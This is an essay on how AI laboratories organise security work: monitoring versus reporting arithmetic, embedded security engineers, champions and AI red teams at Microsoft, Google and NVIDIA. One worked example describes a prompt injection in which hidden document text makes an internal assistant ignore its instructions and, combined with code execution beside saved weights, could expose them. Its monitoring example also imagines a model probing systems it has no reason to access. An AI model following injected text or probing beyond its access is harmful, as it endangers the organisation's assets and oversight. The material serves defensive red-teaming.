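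Musser and colleagues' main argument was that technical fixes can do little to make AI systems more secure in general while current incentives persist. In their view, companies, universities and governments all encourage researchers to pursue small improvements in performance, and organisations that deploy models often treat security as secondary. By some counts, less than 1% of academic AI research was about attacks on models and defences against them.

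The report also described obstacles to sharing information. Some attacks are hard to detect without experience of machine learning, which many security teams lack. Companies that do notice an attack have few trusted places to tell others about it. Several participants from industry and government thought that regular exchanges would help them, but bureaucracy, policy and culture stood in the way. The report recommended closer collaboration between security staff and specialists in adversarial machine learning, and warned organisations against assigning AI work to existing security teams without giving them more training and resources.

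Much of this is social but does not concern trust. A researcher may trust the security team entirely and still spend her week on accuracy because it helps her get promoted. The workshop recorded broad agreement among experts but measured nothing, and individual authors did not necessarily endorse every recommendation. Siva Kumar, who had led the Microsoft interviews, was one of the organisers, so the workshop is not entirely independent support for the interview findings. The group also wanted governments to fund open-source security tools, which suggests that it saw some value in better technology.

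### A worked example of reporting and monitoring

A hypothetical example can show how trust and tooling compare. Suppose an AI organisation has 100 dangerous anomalies in a year, such as a model probing a system it has no reason to access. Automated monitoring catches 60. Researchers notice 20 of the other 40 but report only four of them, so the security team learns of 64 anomalies in total.

If *m* is the share that monitoring catches, *n* the share of the remainder that researchers notice and *r* the share of those that they report, then

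total = 100 × [*m* + (1 − *m*) × *n* × *r*]

The organisation could spend its money on building trust, so that researchers report 80% of what they notice, or on better monitoring, which catches 75 anomalies.

| Change | From monitoring | From researchers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60 | 4 | 64 |
| Researchers report 80% | 60 | 16 | 76 |
| Monitoring catches 75 | 75 | 2.5 | 77.5 |
| Both | 75 | 10 | 85 |

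Better monitoring finds only 1.5 more anomalies than better reporting. If researchers noticed 60% of what monitoring missed, instead of half, better reporting would find more, 79.2 compared with 78. The two are equal when researchers notice about 56%. Better reporting would also find more if the new monitoring caught only 70 anomalies, which would bring its total to 73.

The share of anomalies that monitoring already catches matters even more. Monitoring works best on patterns someone has thought to look for, so it might catch only 30 of 100 anomalies of a new kind. Catching the same 15 points more would bring the total found through monitoring and reports to 50.5, while raising the reporting rate to 80% would bring it to 58. At these rates of noticing and reporting, the extra 15 points of monitoring is better only if monitoring already catches more than 55% of anomalies.

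The formula also assumes that researchers notice half of what monitoring misses, however good the monitoring becomes. But the new monitoring might catch the obvious anomalies, which researchers would have noticed anyway. If all 15 of the extra anomalies it catches were obvious ones, researchers would notice only five of the remaining 25 and report one. The total would be 76, the same as with better reporting.

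Other assumptions favour monitoring. A campaign to build trust might raise the reporting rate only to 50%, for a total of 70. Detected errors differed tenfold between hospital units, but this doesn't show that a manager can get a silent unit to speak up. Researchers might also notice much less than half. Someone who copies model weights with a stolen key may leave no trace in the outputs that researchers read, so better reporting would hardly help. As AI agents take over watching training runs, researchers may also see fewer anomalies themselves.

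The example leaves out false alarms, which take up time whether they come from software or people, and the help that monitoring needs from researchers. An analyst who sees an unusual alert may need a researcher to explain whether the activity was part of an experiment. If analysts without this help wrongly dismissed a tenth of the 75 real alerts, only 67.5 would be left. Even a correct warning is no use if the people who receive it miss its importance, as happened with warnings at OpenAI in 2026.

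### Does trust matter as much as tooling?

The evidence is fairly convincing that people report more in groups where they feel safe, but it does not show that trust matters as much as tooling for security. None of these studies experimentally varied trust between groups and counted the security failures that followed.

Most of the evidence is self-reported. In DORA's survey, the same person described both the organisation's culture and its security practices. Someone who likes their employer might give generous answers to both, which would create a correlation even if trust had no effect. The hospital study was less prone to this problem because nurses rated their units while other people counted the errors. DORA also tested more than 100 possible relationships between the factors it measured, and acknowledged that some could appear by chance.

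The evidence for tools has similar weaknesses. In separate research from 2022, DORA found that respondents who ran tools such as vulnerability scanners in their automated checks were nearly twice as likely to report finding a security flaw in their code or its dependencies. This ratio is not comparable with the 1.6 figure, which is about adopting practices rather than finding flaws, and neither measures whether anyone prevented an attack.

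Good tools may also create trust. DORA concluded in 2023 that culture and technical practices shape each other. Shotwell's advice in RStudio's account suggests how this could happen. A security team can supply a package that handles access to a protected database, so that data scientists don't each have to write their own connection. When the security team changes the connection method, the data scientists only have to install the new version. They get their data without an argument, and have some evidence that the security team is competent and wants to help. A survey taken afterwards would find high trust and good security practices, even though the package came before the trust.

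Some practices depend on tools as well as trust. DORA found that adopting the SLSA practices was associated with having systems that store every version of the code and automatically test each change. Without these systems, scanning all the code consistently would be hard, however much a team trusts its security colleagues. The systems start scans automatically, so even a team that dislikes those colleagues may still run every scan.

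Too much trust can make security worse. The bank manager trusted the security team's ability, and the security analysts trusted the ability of the makers of popular machine-learning libraries, so they did not check.

Edmondson distinguished psychological safety from closeness between colleagues, because members of a close group may become less willing to disagree. A security engineer who is friends with a research group may find it awkward to question a request for access, or to consider that one of them might be stealing. Requiring two people to review every change avoids some of this awkwardness, because the rule applies to everyone, so nobody has to accuse a friend.

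## Security engineers and champions inside research groups

Researchers are more likely to ask security questions if they know whom to ask and expect that person to understand their work. Organisations can provide such a contact in three ways. An embedded security engineer belongs to the security team but works day to day inside one research group. A security partner also belongs to the security team but looks after several groups. A security champion is a member of the research group who takes on security duties part-time.

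Companies use these names loosely, and a job that one company calls "embedded" may be a partner's job elsewhere. It helps to look at who controls the person's time and pay. Details vary, but a typical version of each arrangement looks like this:

| | Embedded engineer | Partner | Champion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays | Security team, sometimes sharing the cost with research | Security team | Research group |
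| Who sets priorities | Research leader day to day, within limits agreed with security | Head of security, after hearing from each group | Research manager, with requests from security |
| Who reviews performance | Security manager, with comments from the research leader | Security manager, with comments from several groups | Research manager |
| Time for each group | Most of the week | A few hours to a day a week | About half a day a week |

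### The embedded engineer

The head of security and the research leader first agree how long the placement will last, what the engineer may decide alone and what must go to the central team. The engineer then gets the same accounts and meeting invitations as the researchers.

A security engineer who joins a research group first needs to learn how its researchers work. In the mnemonic security podcast episode *ML Engineers these days*, Kyle Gallatin, a machine-learning engineer at the careers platform Handshake, suggested that security staff train a model themselves, using whatever tutorials the company has. Gallatin estimated that in a week he might install five new Python libraries and download five models to compare. He might do this in a notebook, outside the automated checks that cover ordinary code. A security engineer who has worked this way will see that requiring approval for every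 download would produce ten requests a week from one person.

After that, a normal week might begin with the group's planning meeting, where he hears that someone wants to train on a partner company's data. He sets up storage with the right permissions before the data arrives. He spends two days writing a tool that checks downloaded model files, and an afternoon removing access for people who have left the project. One day a week he goes back to the security team to hear about new threats and tell his colleagues there what the group is planning.

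When a researcher reports that every contractor can read the saved weights, the group's security engineer or champion can correct the permissions directly and record the problem in the central team's system. If the logs suggest that someone has copied the weights, the engineer or champion calls the security colleague on duty at once, and shouldn't need the research leader's permission to do so.

### The partner

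The security team divides the research groups among its engineers and tells each group which engineer is its partner. The role resembles the "security buddy" that Microsoft assigned to each software product, except that a partner has several groups and the work doesn't end with a release. Partners meet regularly with each group's leader, review plans for large experiments and hold open hours for questions. A partner might spend one day a week with each of four groups and the fifth day handling urgent requests for the whole security team, although the group with the biggest training run will probably take more than one day.

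A security engineer who covers several research groups misses most of each group's meetings, so he hears about problems later than an embedded engineer would. But he can compare groups, and if three have each invented their own way of storing keys, he can ask the central team to build one good system for all three. Researchers bring him problems directly or post them in a channel that his security colleagues also read, so someone can answer when he is away.

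### The champion

Before a researcher becomes a security champion, her manager has to agree to release some of her time. The security team then trains her and gives her a short list of duties. *Security champions* (2025), a standard from the UK Health Security Agency (UKHSA), recommends that champions take part in threat modelling, design reviews and incident response. It also requires that they get time and training. A team gets the top rating if it has a named champion who is trained and active. The top rating for attendance at security meetings requires going at least monthly.

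In a typical week a champion might spend an hour answering colleagues' questions, such as whether a downloaded file is safe to open, and an hour updating the record of where the group's data is stored. The rest might go on training or following up an old problem. She passes anything serious to the group's partner or the security colleague on duty. Other researchers can also contact either of them directly, since the champion may be on holiday or may have made the mistake herself.

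Champions can start with modest duties. *Waypoints and Pitfalls for R&D Organizations*, published by the software security foundation OWASP, is an engineering leader's account of running a champion programme for five years in the research and development arm of a multinational. At first, he asked his champions only to diagram how data moved through their teams' systems and label the data by sensitivity, not to analyse threats. The diagrams helped the teams with their own work, which made the champions' time easier to justify. He later added duties such as security testing and watching for suspicious events.

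He had assumed the chemistry department did not need champions, until he found that its laboratory equipment depended on sophisticated software and networks. He then recruited champions there and trained them in network security.

### Six engineers for 300 researchers

Suppose a laboratory has six security engineers and 300 researchers in 20 groups of 15. If it embeds each engineer full-time in a different group, 90 researchers will have an engineer in their group and 210 will not.

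Covering every group would take 14 more engineers. Anthropic's *Staff+ Application Security Engineer* (2025) advertises a salary of $320,000 to $485,000, so their salaries would total about $4.5 million to $6.8 million a year. A frontier laboratory could pay that, though it might struggle to find 14 people who know both fields.

As partners, the same six engineers could cover all 20 groups. If each spent one day a week on central duties and the other 32 hours with their three or four groups, each group would get a little under ten hours a week on average.

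Champions cost less. One for every 15 researchers makes 20 new contacts. At a tenth of their time they contribute 80 hours a week, the equivalent of two full-time staff, and the laboratory gives up less than 1% of its research time. However, champions also need help from the security team. If each champion gives *c* hours a week and takes up *s* hours of a security engineer's time, the net gain in full-time staff is

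gain = 20 × (*c* − *s*) / 40

If each champion gives four hours and needs one hour of help, the gain is 1.5 staff. If a deadline cuts each champion's contribution to one hour and she still needs an hour of help, the gain is zero.

Training can also use up a champion's allotted time. Secure Code Warrior, which sells security training, quotes a manager at the software company Sage, which has more than 200 champions. She spoke of a champion spending 3.5 hours a week, or 10% of her time, on building skills. A champion allotted only that 10% for the role would have no time left for colleagues' questions.

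The estimate of two extra staff is therefore generous, and the 20 contacts are probably more valuable. A champion may take far longer than a security engineer to find a fault in an access rule, but she already knows which experiment is running tonight. For a laboratory of this size, six partners with three or four champions each seem better than six embedded engineers, unless one group handles something so valuable that it needs its own engineer.

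### What AI companies describe

Frontier laboratories have not always had enough security staff to make this choice. In *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights* (2024), Jeffrey Ladish recalled that he and Ben Mann were the only members of Anthropic's security team in 2022, and both worked on it part-time. "It was a very nervous place to be emotionally," he said. By February 2024 the team had a few dozen people under Jason Clinton, formerly of Google, and expected to double soon. Ladish had left in 2022, so he described the later team as an outsider. He still guessed that most laboratories could not fully protect themselves against well-resourced criminals, let alone the most capable states.

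Anthropic now uses the word "embedded" for two rather different jobs. In one, application security engineers act as an "embedded security owner" for product, infrastructure and research teams. But they belong to the security department and share a rotation for incidents and urgent reviews, so their role is closer to a partner's than to a team member's. According to another Anthropic job description, their manager runs "security partnerships" and works with product and research teams on good practice.

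Anthropic's *Security Labs Engineer* describes a role closer to true embedding. The engineer works with the groups responsible for pretraining, reinforcement learning and inference (running trained models) to find out whether their work could continue under extreme security. One project is to build a mock research environment with strict isolation and measure how much it reduces productivity. Another is to test whether researchers could work without ever accessing the raw weights. The engineer keeps a record of the difficulties researchers face, which the company uses to design its real high-security environments.

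These projects last about six months and have agreed criteria for stopping. The security team chooses the questions, so the engineer is there partly to study the researchers' work and partly to help with it. That may make the engineer less likely to adopt the researchers' priorities, but the researchers might reasonably wonder what they get in return for being slowed down.

Anthropic's guide for security job candidates also mentions the aim that "every engineer can be a security champion". The company wants to provide standards, training and tools that make secure habits normal for everyone. This differs from a champion programme because making everyone a champion doesn't give any particular person half a day a week for the job.

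OpenAI seems to rely more on central teams. Its job description for *Security Engineer, Infrastructure Security* lists "enabling researchers" among the security team's principles and describes projects such as encrypting saved copies of models. In another, security software engineers work with research engineers to build protection into the computing clusters. *Senior Technical Program Manager* calls security a "cross-cutting function" and makes programme managers responsible for aligning teams. None of these descriptions places a security engineer inside a research group, although OpenAI may do so without advertising it.

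Google DeepMind's *Research Engineer, Agentic Security & Privacy Post-Training for Gemini, DeepMind* describes a full-time specialist on a research team that trains the company's Gemini models. The specialist develops training data and methods to make AI agents more secure without making them less capable. This work concerns the model's behaviour, so the specialist would not necessarily know who can read the cluster's storage. *Security Engineer, Product Security* describes an engineer who works with researchers to find threats to the systems on which they train models and run experiments. The company also has a red team that embeds with product teams while they design AI agents, according to its *Senior Security Engineer, Agentic Red Team*.

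John Flynn, the company's head of security, has brought scientists into his own team. He told SecurityWeek that he had taught himself a great deal about AI before joining, and a year into the job felt comfortable with both security and research. If someone that experienced still had much to learn on arrival, a security engineer on a six-month placement may leave just as they become useful.

Microsoft applies a similar idea to senior management. Igor Tsyganskiy became its chief information security officer (CISO) at the end of 2023, and the company appointed deputy CISOs for its main products and functions during 2024. GeekWire reported 13 of them in product groups that September, and SecurityWeek's *CISO Conversations* gave a total of 14. Each deputy reports to Tsyganskiy and, where relevant, to the head of their product. Mark Russinovich, the deputy for the cloud service Azure, therefore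 also reports to Scott Guthrie, who runs Microsoft's cloud and AI division. Ann Johnson, another deputy, noted that large banks have long had security officers for individual lines of business.

The deputies have a clear route to Microsoft's leaders through the company-wide security programme, which they jointly oversee. The Stack reported in May 2024 that executives would review the programme's progress weekly and the board quarterly, and that part of senior leaders' pay would depend on meeting security plans. A US government review board had recently criticised Microsoft's culture for neglecting security, after Russian and Chinese groups broke into the company's systems.

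The deputy for AI, Yonatan Zunger, leads a team whose work includes AI research, testing generative AI software before release, and responding to incidents. He told Microsoft's security blog that treating security, privacy and safety as separate is a mistake. If the security and privacy teams each think a problem belongs to the other, nobody fixes it. A research group with a separate contact for each subject could have the same trouble.

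All of this is what the companies say they do or want to do. Job descriptions do not show how many people hold the jobs or whether researchers consult them. The accounts of Microsoft's arrangement come from the company and from deputies with an obvious stake in it, and none compares security before and after the appointments.

### Studies of champions in software companies

Most research on champions is about ordinary software. Gutfleisch, Schöps and colleagues (2023), in *Security Champions Without Support*, followed the appointment of champions at a large e-commerce company with five development teams. They used OWASP's Software Assurance Maturity Model to measure how far each team had adopted secure practices, and held 15 interviews with champions and developers.

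Adoption varied widely between the teams. The champions also differed in knowledge and commitment, but they agreed that the company's security experts and managers gave them too little support. The researchers concluded that appointing champions is not enough without resources and commitment from the whole organisation. Five teams in one company are too few to show which kind of support matters most, but their results should have been more alike if having a champion were enough.

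*Facilitating Security Champions in software projects* reports a survey of 73 champions and 11 interviews at the Norwegian software company Visma. The champions differed notably in why they did the job and what they thought it involved. Knowing this is useful for designing a programme, but champions' descriptions of their own work cannot establish whether their teams became more secure.

Other studies help explain why companies want champions. In *Care and Feeding of Your Security Champion*, Jaatun and Cruzes (2021) used a case study to suggest how to establish and maintain the role in teams that develop software in short cycles. They observed that such teams often fail to prioritise security or cannot see why it matters to their project, and argued that each team needs someone to rely on. Three of the 16 practitioners interviewed for *Secure Software Engineering in the Financial Services*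 (2021) brought up champions. They described training senior programmers to be the security team's direct contacts, so that other developers could concentrate on features.

Evidence about embedded engineers and partners is weaker still, and is mostly recollections. Gallatin remembered security staff arriving at the end of a project, finding that his team had not followed the rules, and delaying the product by two weeks. He also admitted that his team hadn't told them about the project earlier. His relations with security were more strained at Pfizer, where his team rarely dealt with them, than at later companies, where security staff acted as partners. But the later companies also had stronger engineering cultures.

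The discouraging findings probably apply to research groups more than the encouraging ones do. Researchers are at least as short of time as developers, and a champion without support would struggle in either place. The benefits are less certain because a research group may abandon an experiment within weeks, while a developer who champions one product can use what she learns for years. Gallatin pointed out that many machine-learning specialists come from academic research and have little experience of building software at scale, so they may need more training before they can advise others. But security teams usually know less about research than about software development, so each new contact may teach them more.

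A laboratory could measure the effect of its own champions. *Evaluation of Security Training and Awareness Programs* (2021) describes a proposal from the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, to compare behaviour such as reporting rates in departments with and without champions. It adds that organisations could examine whether departments with more champions per head report more, but warns that a correlation would not prove that champions caused the difference. For example, a manager who encourages openness might both appoint a champion and receive more reports.

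The laboratory with 20 groups could reduce this problem by giving champions to ten randomly chosen groups now and to the other ten six months later. During those months, the security team could leave a harmless fake key in each group's code and record how long it took someone to report it. Comparing ten groups with ten others would detect only a large difference, but it would be more informative than asking the champions whether they felt useful.

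### How the arrangements fail

An embedded engineer shares the research group's deadlines and may gradually adopt its priorities. When the researchers ask for a temporary exception to an access rule, the engineer understands why they need it but may forget to ask who will end it. Russinovich told SecurityWeek that security leaders who alienate the people they work with become ineffective. That is true, but not wanting to alienate researchers also puts pressure on an embedded engineer to agree with them.

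To limit the conflict, the security team usually keeps paying and reviewing the engineer, and a colleague from outside the group approves large exceptions. A company can also move the engineer to another group after a year or two, but it then loses much of what he has learned. Microsoft's double reporting lines give each deputy a superior outside the product, but they cannot remove the conflict entirely. Russinovich, for example, is also Azure's chief technology officer, so he helps direct the technology whose risks he has to judge.

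Champions are more likely to drop security work when a deadline approaches, since their own managers will judge them on research. In the OWASP account, nobody had explained a champion's duties to a project manager, so he complained that they were holding up his project. Managers who had supported the programme also became less enthusiastic when its leader asked champions to build security features. The leader regained their support by showing how the features would help their teams' business goals.

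Forrester's *Four Things You Should Know About Security Champions Networks (But Probably Don’t)* attributes much of this to vague, growing duties, and recommends a narrow role with an agreed amount of time. In a research group, the manager could write the half-day into the champion's workload and count it in her performance review, so that she isn't doing the work as a favour to the security team in her spare time.

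Security teams can also ask less of champions. Hocke and Cano, in *Security Champions*, recommend breaking difficult topics into smaller pieces and presenting them clearly so they take less effort to follow. For example, a champion could get a one-page guide to opening model files safely instead of the company's full security policy. Opdenbusch (2025), a researcher at Ruhr University Bochum, described a programme that replaced fortnightly meetings with small groups that worked on their own projects and reported to each other every four weeks. He recommended holding fewer meetings of all the champions.

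Another danger is that a good contact becomes the security team's only contact in the group. *Security champions*, a page of working notes, quotes an engineer who thinks that a lone champion collects knowledge and control that the rest of the team should share. Colleagues then wait for her approval and stop thinking about security themselves. If she leaves, the security team may suddenly lose touch with the group.

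Having two contacts is safer than having one. If each is away or too busy in one week out of five, a group with one contact has nobody available in 20% of weeks, compared with 4% for a group with two, provided that their absences are independent. They often won't be, because the same deadline can occupy both contacts, so a partner outside the group is a better reserve than a second champion inside it. A shared channel lets researchers reach the security team when neither contact is free.

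Some champions overstep their role. One in the OWASP programme helped to attack another team's application to look for weaknesses, without proper training or that team's permission. He caused no significant damage, but the programme's leader had to explain the episode to several worried colleagues and then added training on safe testing. In an AI laboratory, a similar test could interrupt an expensive training run or look to the security team like a real intrusion.

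## Joint teams that test models and build security tools

The champion who attacked another team's application knew how to look for weaknesses but not how to do it safely. Some companies give this work to a permanent AI red team of security specialists and data scientists who attack the company's own AI systems full-time. The team moves from system to system, whereas an embedded engineer belongs to one research group.

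Companies put security specialists and AI researchers on the same team because few people have both sets of skills, as Daniel Fabian, who heads Google's red teams, explained in Help Net Security's *Google’s AI Red Team*. A company can pair a skilled hacker who has never tampered with a model with someone who has.

### One assessment, from request to repair

Suppose a research group has built an assistant that answers questions about past experiments. It searches the group's documents, and if someone asks for a chart, it writes and runs a short program. The group wants to open the assistant to the whole company and asks the red team to test it first.

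The two teams first agree on the scope. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025), by Microsoft's AI red team, recommends starting with the possible harm and working backwards to the ways an attacker could cause it. Here the worst harm might be that a contractor who can use the assistant gets hold of the model weights. According to *How Google Does It* (Fabian and Rosenblatt, 2026), Google's team also decides who the imaginary attacker is, what he can do and what he wants. The data scientist can help rule out tests that would waste time. For example, a small model that can't read encoded text won't follow instructions hidden in it.

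They also agree on rules for testing. Google forbids its red team to touch real customer data, so the testers create artificial accounts to attack. They log everything they do, which lets defenders tell the test from a real intrusion and check afterwards which of the testers' steps they missed. The research group might also ban testing on the cluster during a big training run.

Next, the testers learn how the system works, mostly by asking questions. The security specialist traces where data enters and leaves, and whose permissions the assistant uses when it opens a document. The data scientist asks which model the assistant runs on and what instructions the group has given it. The researchers may be the only people who know that a dashboard from an old experiment is still running. NVIDIA warns that MLflow and TensorBoard, two common tools for tracking experiments, don't require a login by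 default.

According to NVIDIA's introduction to its red team, the team divides testing by skill. Security staff gather information about the system and look for ordinary software flaws, machine-learning researchers look for weaknesses in the model, and responsible-AI staff consider how people could misuse it. In this example, the data scientist finds that text hidden in a document can make the assistant ignore its instructions, an attack called prompt injection. The security specialist finds that the assistant's programs run on a machine that can also read the group's saved weights. The first weakness alone might only spoil a chart, and the second does little harm as long as the assistant writes only the programs it should. Together, they could allow anyone who can add a document to obtain the weights.

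The testers then have to report how often the attack works. An ordinary software flaw usually behaves the same way every time, but in CSO Online's *AI red teaming comes of age* (2026), Dane Sherrets of the security company HackerOne pointed out that an attack on an AI system might work once in 100 attempts, or ten times, or 90. If it works with probability *p* on each independent attempt, the chance of seeing it at least once in *n* attempts is

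1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>

If an attack works 1% of the time, testers who try it 50 times have only about a 40% chance of seeing it succeed. They would need 299 attempts for a 95% chance.

The research group makes the repairs. It can move the assistant's programs to an isolated machine with no access to the weights, much as NVIDIA advised in October 2025. The hidden text is harder to deal with because, as NVIDIA notes, restricting who can add material often damages the application. An assistant that summarises a day's email, for example, has to read messages from strangers. The group might let users choose which documents to search, and accept some remaining risk.

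Finally, the red team repeats the attack and tries variations on it, because a repair can create new weaknesses. Microsoft's team went through several rounds of attack and repair with Phi-3, a family of language models. If the repair to the assistant cuts the attack's success rate from 20% to 1%, all of the red team's first 50 attempts would fail about 60% of the time. The team might then wrongly conclude that the attack no longer works, even though an attacker with a script could try it thousands of times.

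### Where findings stall

A finding is most likely to stall when the testers hand it over to the people who must repair the system. Microsoft's AI red team only identifies risks, and the product teams have the staff and money to fix them. This division of work makes sense because a product team knows its own system best, but that team also has a launch date to meet.

*Organization Matters* (Ren, Cheon and Li, 2025) draws on interviews with 17 people in or close to red teaming in China. Testing often came after developers had finished a product and just before its release, when a serious fault is expensive to fix. One tester's team used an AI system to make up news of weather disasters. Managers first thought the entertaining results might attract people to the product, but later angrily ordered the team to stop its attacks. "They want the blue team to win," the tester said, meaning the defenders.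 Another participant said his team's discussions never went beyond the list of keywords it had to monitor.

These interviews can't show how common such conflicts are. Five participants were university researchers, and more than half of the group had less than a year's experience of red teaming.

Findings from testing one application can also fail to reach the developers of others. One of NVIDIA's three main findings in October 2025 was about applications displaying links or images that can send private data to an attacker's server. A security researcher had publicly described the problem in mid-2023, but NVIDIA's red team was still finding it two years later. Fabian told Help Net Security that Google applies the lessons of an exercise to every product that could benefit. His team also writes up its attacks as stories for the system's owners, the defenders and senior management, partly to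 attract investment in safety.

When Google's red team finds a problem with no simple fix, it takes the problem to the company's researchers, who look for a new defence. Fabian said that Google doesn't launch a feature unless it can do so safely. This policy gives the red team some influence over products, but not over experiments, because they aren't launched.

### The teams at NVIDIA, Microsoft and Google

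The three companies organise their AI red teams differently:

| | NVIDIA | Microsoft | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members | Offensive security staff and data scientists | A wider mix, including a psychologist, a linguist and a bioweapons specialist | Specialists in attacking AI, who work with the traditional red team's hackers |
| Place in the company | Part of information security | Separate organisation from the traditional red team | Beside the traditional red team, under one leader |
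| Typical work | Assessing AI applications before they go into production | Testing models and products for security flaws and harmful outputs | Simulating a particular attacker from first access to final goal |

Microsoft's team, formed in 2018, has probably broadened its work the most. It began by testing for ordinary security flaws and evasion attacks on older kinds of model. Siva Kumar, its founder, told CSO Online that the team's tools stopped working when GPT-4 arrived, so it had to build new ones. It also had to imitate a wider range of people, including foreign spies and what the team calls a "teenager with a potty mouth". In 2025 he told SC Media that members were fluent in 17 languages.

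By October 2024 the team had carried out more than 80 operations on over 100 products. Testing everything by hand had become impractical, so the team built PyRIT, a free tool that generates attacks and scores the answers. Bullwinkel and colleagues still rely on people to choose which risks matter and to judge answers in specialised fields such as medicine.

Google's arrangement makes it easier to combine skills in one attack. In Fabian's fictional example, the traditional red team compromises an employee's account, and the AI red team uses that access to tamper with a model. Microsoft's two red teams are also working together more closely. Pete Bryan, technical lead of the AI red team, told CSO Online that AI agents combine the risks of ordinary software with those of AI.

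Agents are also changing the work at the other two companies. NVIDIA's *AI Red Team* page lists five articles from January to July 2026, four of them related to agents. In *The Evolving Role of the Red Team*, Fabian (2026) advises red teams to build their own attacking agents one piece at a time. A team might first automate its scouting, then the break-in, and later connect the pieces so they can carry out a whole attack.

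The three teams broadly agree that much of the danger lies in how models are built into applications. Microsoft's team found that simple attacks often work as well as mathematically sophisticated ones, and that older kinds of security flaw still matter. In one video application, the problem was an outdated component, which the developers updated and isolated. NVIDIA's three main findings all concerned how applications used a model. Fabian and Rosenblatt write that the vast majority of AI security problems appear only after a company builds a model into a product, and that a model by itself rarely attracts attackers, except those who want to steal its weights.

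That is a very large exception for a frontier laboratory. These accounts mostly cover products, so they are a better guide to working with product developers than with the researchers who train models.

### Cross-training

People on a joint team learn from each other. NVIDIA reports that its traditional red-team members have contributed to academic papers, while its data scientists have received CVEs, the public reference numbers for software flaws. Each group gets some of the recognition that the other values. NVIDIA calls the gains in learning and effectiveness "undeniable" but gives no figures.

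In 2023 NVIDIA also ran a two-day course at Black Hat, a security conference, for security professionals whose employers wanted them to assess AI products. It had more than 20 notebooks and 200 slides, and covered topics from basic numerical programming to attacks on large language models. The instructors admitted that "it was a lot" and thought most attendees were beginners. Working in notebooks was probably useful in itself, since security staff are often unfamiliar with them.

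The next year, NVIDIA (2024) gave another two-day course at Black Hat with the company Dreadnode. This time the students included data scientists as well as security engineers and heads of security. They learned how models work, then practised attacks in lab exercises at their own pace. NVIDIA also offers a self-paced version online.

NVIDIA's accounts of the two courses describe the material and the instructors' impressions but report no measured effects, such as whether students later found more flaws or asked for help sooner. NVIDIA could have tested for an effect by giving students an unfamiliar system to assess before the course and another three months afterwards. Even a large improvement would be little evidence of trust between teams, because a data scientist can learn at a conference how to poison a model without meeting her company's security staff.

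A tabletop exercise, in which people talk through an imaginary incident, may be better for that. NVIDIA suggests several, including one in which someone has altered a company's production models in storage that was open to the public. The participants have to work out who is responsible for the models and whether that person would notice the change. Neither a security team nor a research team is likely to know all the answers.

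John Flynn, Google DeepMind's head of security, puts more weight on individual curiosity. He told SecurityWeek that security staff who want to reach the top of their field should spend nights and weekends playing with AI instead of waiting for someone to teach them. This may work for enthusiasts, but a company that relies on it will mainly train staff who have free time outside work.

### Tools that researchers build for security staff

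A red team mostly tells researchers about problems with their models. In return, researchers can build tools that security staff want, and Google has the best-documented examples.

Project Zero, a Google team that hunts for unknown software flaws, ran a project called Naptime to see whether language models could help. It grew into Big Sleep, a collaboration with Google DeepMind. Google Project Zero (2024) announced that the Big Sleep agent had found an exploitable flaw in SQLite, a widely used database engine. Attackers often look for variants of flaws that developers have already fixed, so the team gave the agent recent changes to SQLite's code and asked it to look for related problems. SQLite's developers fixed the flaw the day it was reported, before it reached an official release. The team then tried to find the same flaw by fuzzing, but had not found it after 150 hours of processor time.

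The team thought at the time that a fuzzer built for the target would probably do at least as well as the agent. Models have improved a lot since then. At a congressional hearing in June 2026, Chris Meserole, head of the industry-funded Frontier Model Forum, testified that frontier agents could find new vulnerabilities on their own.

CodeMender, another Google agent, repairs flaws as well as finding them. It works out the cause, writes a patch and checks that the patch doesn't break anything else. Popa and Flynn (2025), in *Introducing CodeMender*, reported that in six months the project had contributed 72 security fixes to open-source software, and human researchers had reviewed every patch before submitting it. By July 2026, Google was offering customers a preview version in which developers approve each patch (Gerstenhaber and Viernickel, 2026, *Now in preview*).

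Security teams also help research teams. In *Testimony of Sandra Joyce*, Joyce (2026) told the same hearing that her threat intelligence group at Google shares what it learns from fighting attackers with Google DeepMind, which uses it to make models more secure.

None of this shows that the exchange built trust, because Google's accounts give the number of flaws and patches but not what the two groups thought of each other before and after. Three of the 16 people credited on Big Sleep are also among the 13 credited on CodeMender, which is a small hint of trust, since people tend to avoid repeating a miserable collaboration. But their managers may have assigned them, and all three may have come from the same group. People who join such projects may also trust each other already.

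Even if these projects did create trust, it might not extend to other security staff. The security engineers who look for flaws in code aren't necessarily the ones who decide whether a researcher can copy model weights, so a researcher could get on well with Project Zero and still dread asking for access.

### Whether everyone else stops looking

One objection to a specialist team is that everyone else may leave the problem to it, as a bank manager did when he left the safety of his models to the security team. Feffer and Sinha (2024), in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, accept that red teaming can be useful but argue that presenting it as a cure for every risk verges on "security theater". A red team also can't examine everything. Microsoft's red team carried out about 80 operations between 2021 and October 2024, or about two a month, while a large research group may start more experiments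 than that in a day.

However, people don't necessarily take more care when there are no specialists. Almost none of the people Mink and colleagues interviewed had a specialist team to rely on, yet only one had put a defence in place. Having such a team might still make the few careful people less careful, but most of those interviewed already took little care.

Microsoft divides the work, describing red teaming as the first step, after which other groups measure and manage the risks. Product teams have to make the fixes, so they can't hand the whole problem to the red team. But they may still assume that anything the red team didn't mention is safe, and a short test doesn't justify that assumption.

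Free tools such as PyRIT and NVIDIA's garak let developers do some of the testing themselves, which leaves the red team more time for unusual attacks. In 2024, garak could try nearly 120 kinds of probe on a language model. But 11 of the 15 red teamers in Ren and colleagues' main interviews had high hopes for automated tools and yet didn't rely on the ones available. A developer who knows less about attacks might take a clean result more seriously than a red teamer would.

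A company could check whether its developers and researchers rely too much on the red team. Before each test, the system's owners would list the weaknesses they expect, and the red team would later count how many of its findings were on the list. If the owners predict two out of ten findings in the first year and the same share three years later, they probably aren't learning to spot weaknesses themselves.

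## Shared frameworks and a common vocabulary

A red team can compare its findings with a research group's predictions only if both describe weaknesses in the same terms. A researcher might predict that a model will be "brittle on rare inputs" while the red team reports an "evasion attack", and neither would notice that the attack confirmed the prediction. Companies and governments have published several frameworks partly to prevent such misunderstandings. Most of these frameworks list the parts of an AI system, the ways someone could harm them and the available defences.

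### Cooperation without full agreement

*Institutional Ecology, 'Translations' and Boundary Objects* (Star and Griesemer, 1989) describes how a zoology museum in Berkeley, California, got useful work out of people who wanted different things. The museum's director wanted evidence for his ideas about evolution, amateur collectors wanted to preserve a record of the state's wildlife, and trappers wanted money. The collectors and the biologists used maps with the same outline of California, but the collectors' maps showed trails and campsites while the biologists' showed ecological zones. The museum also gave collectors a standard form for recording where and when they found each animal, so they could contribute to the science without learning the theory.

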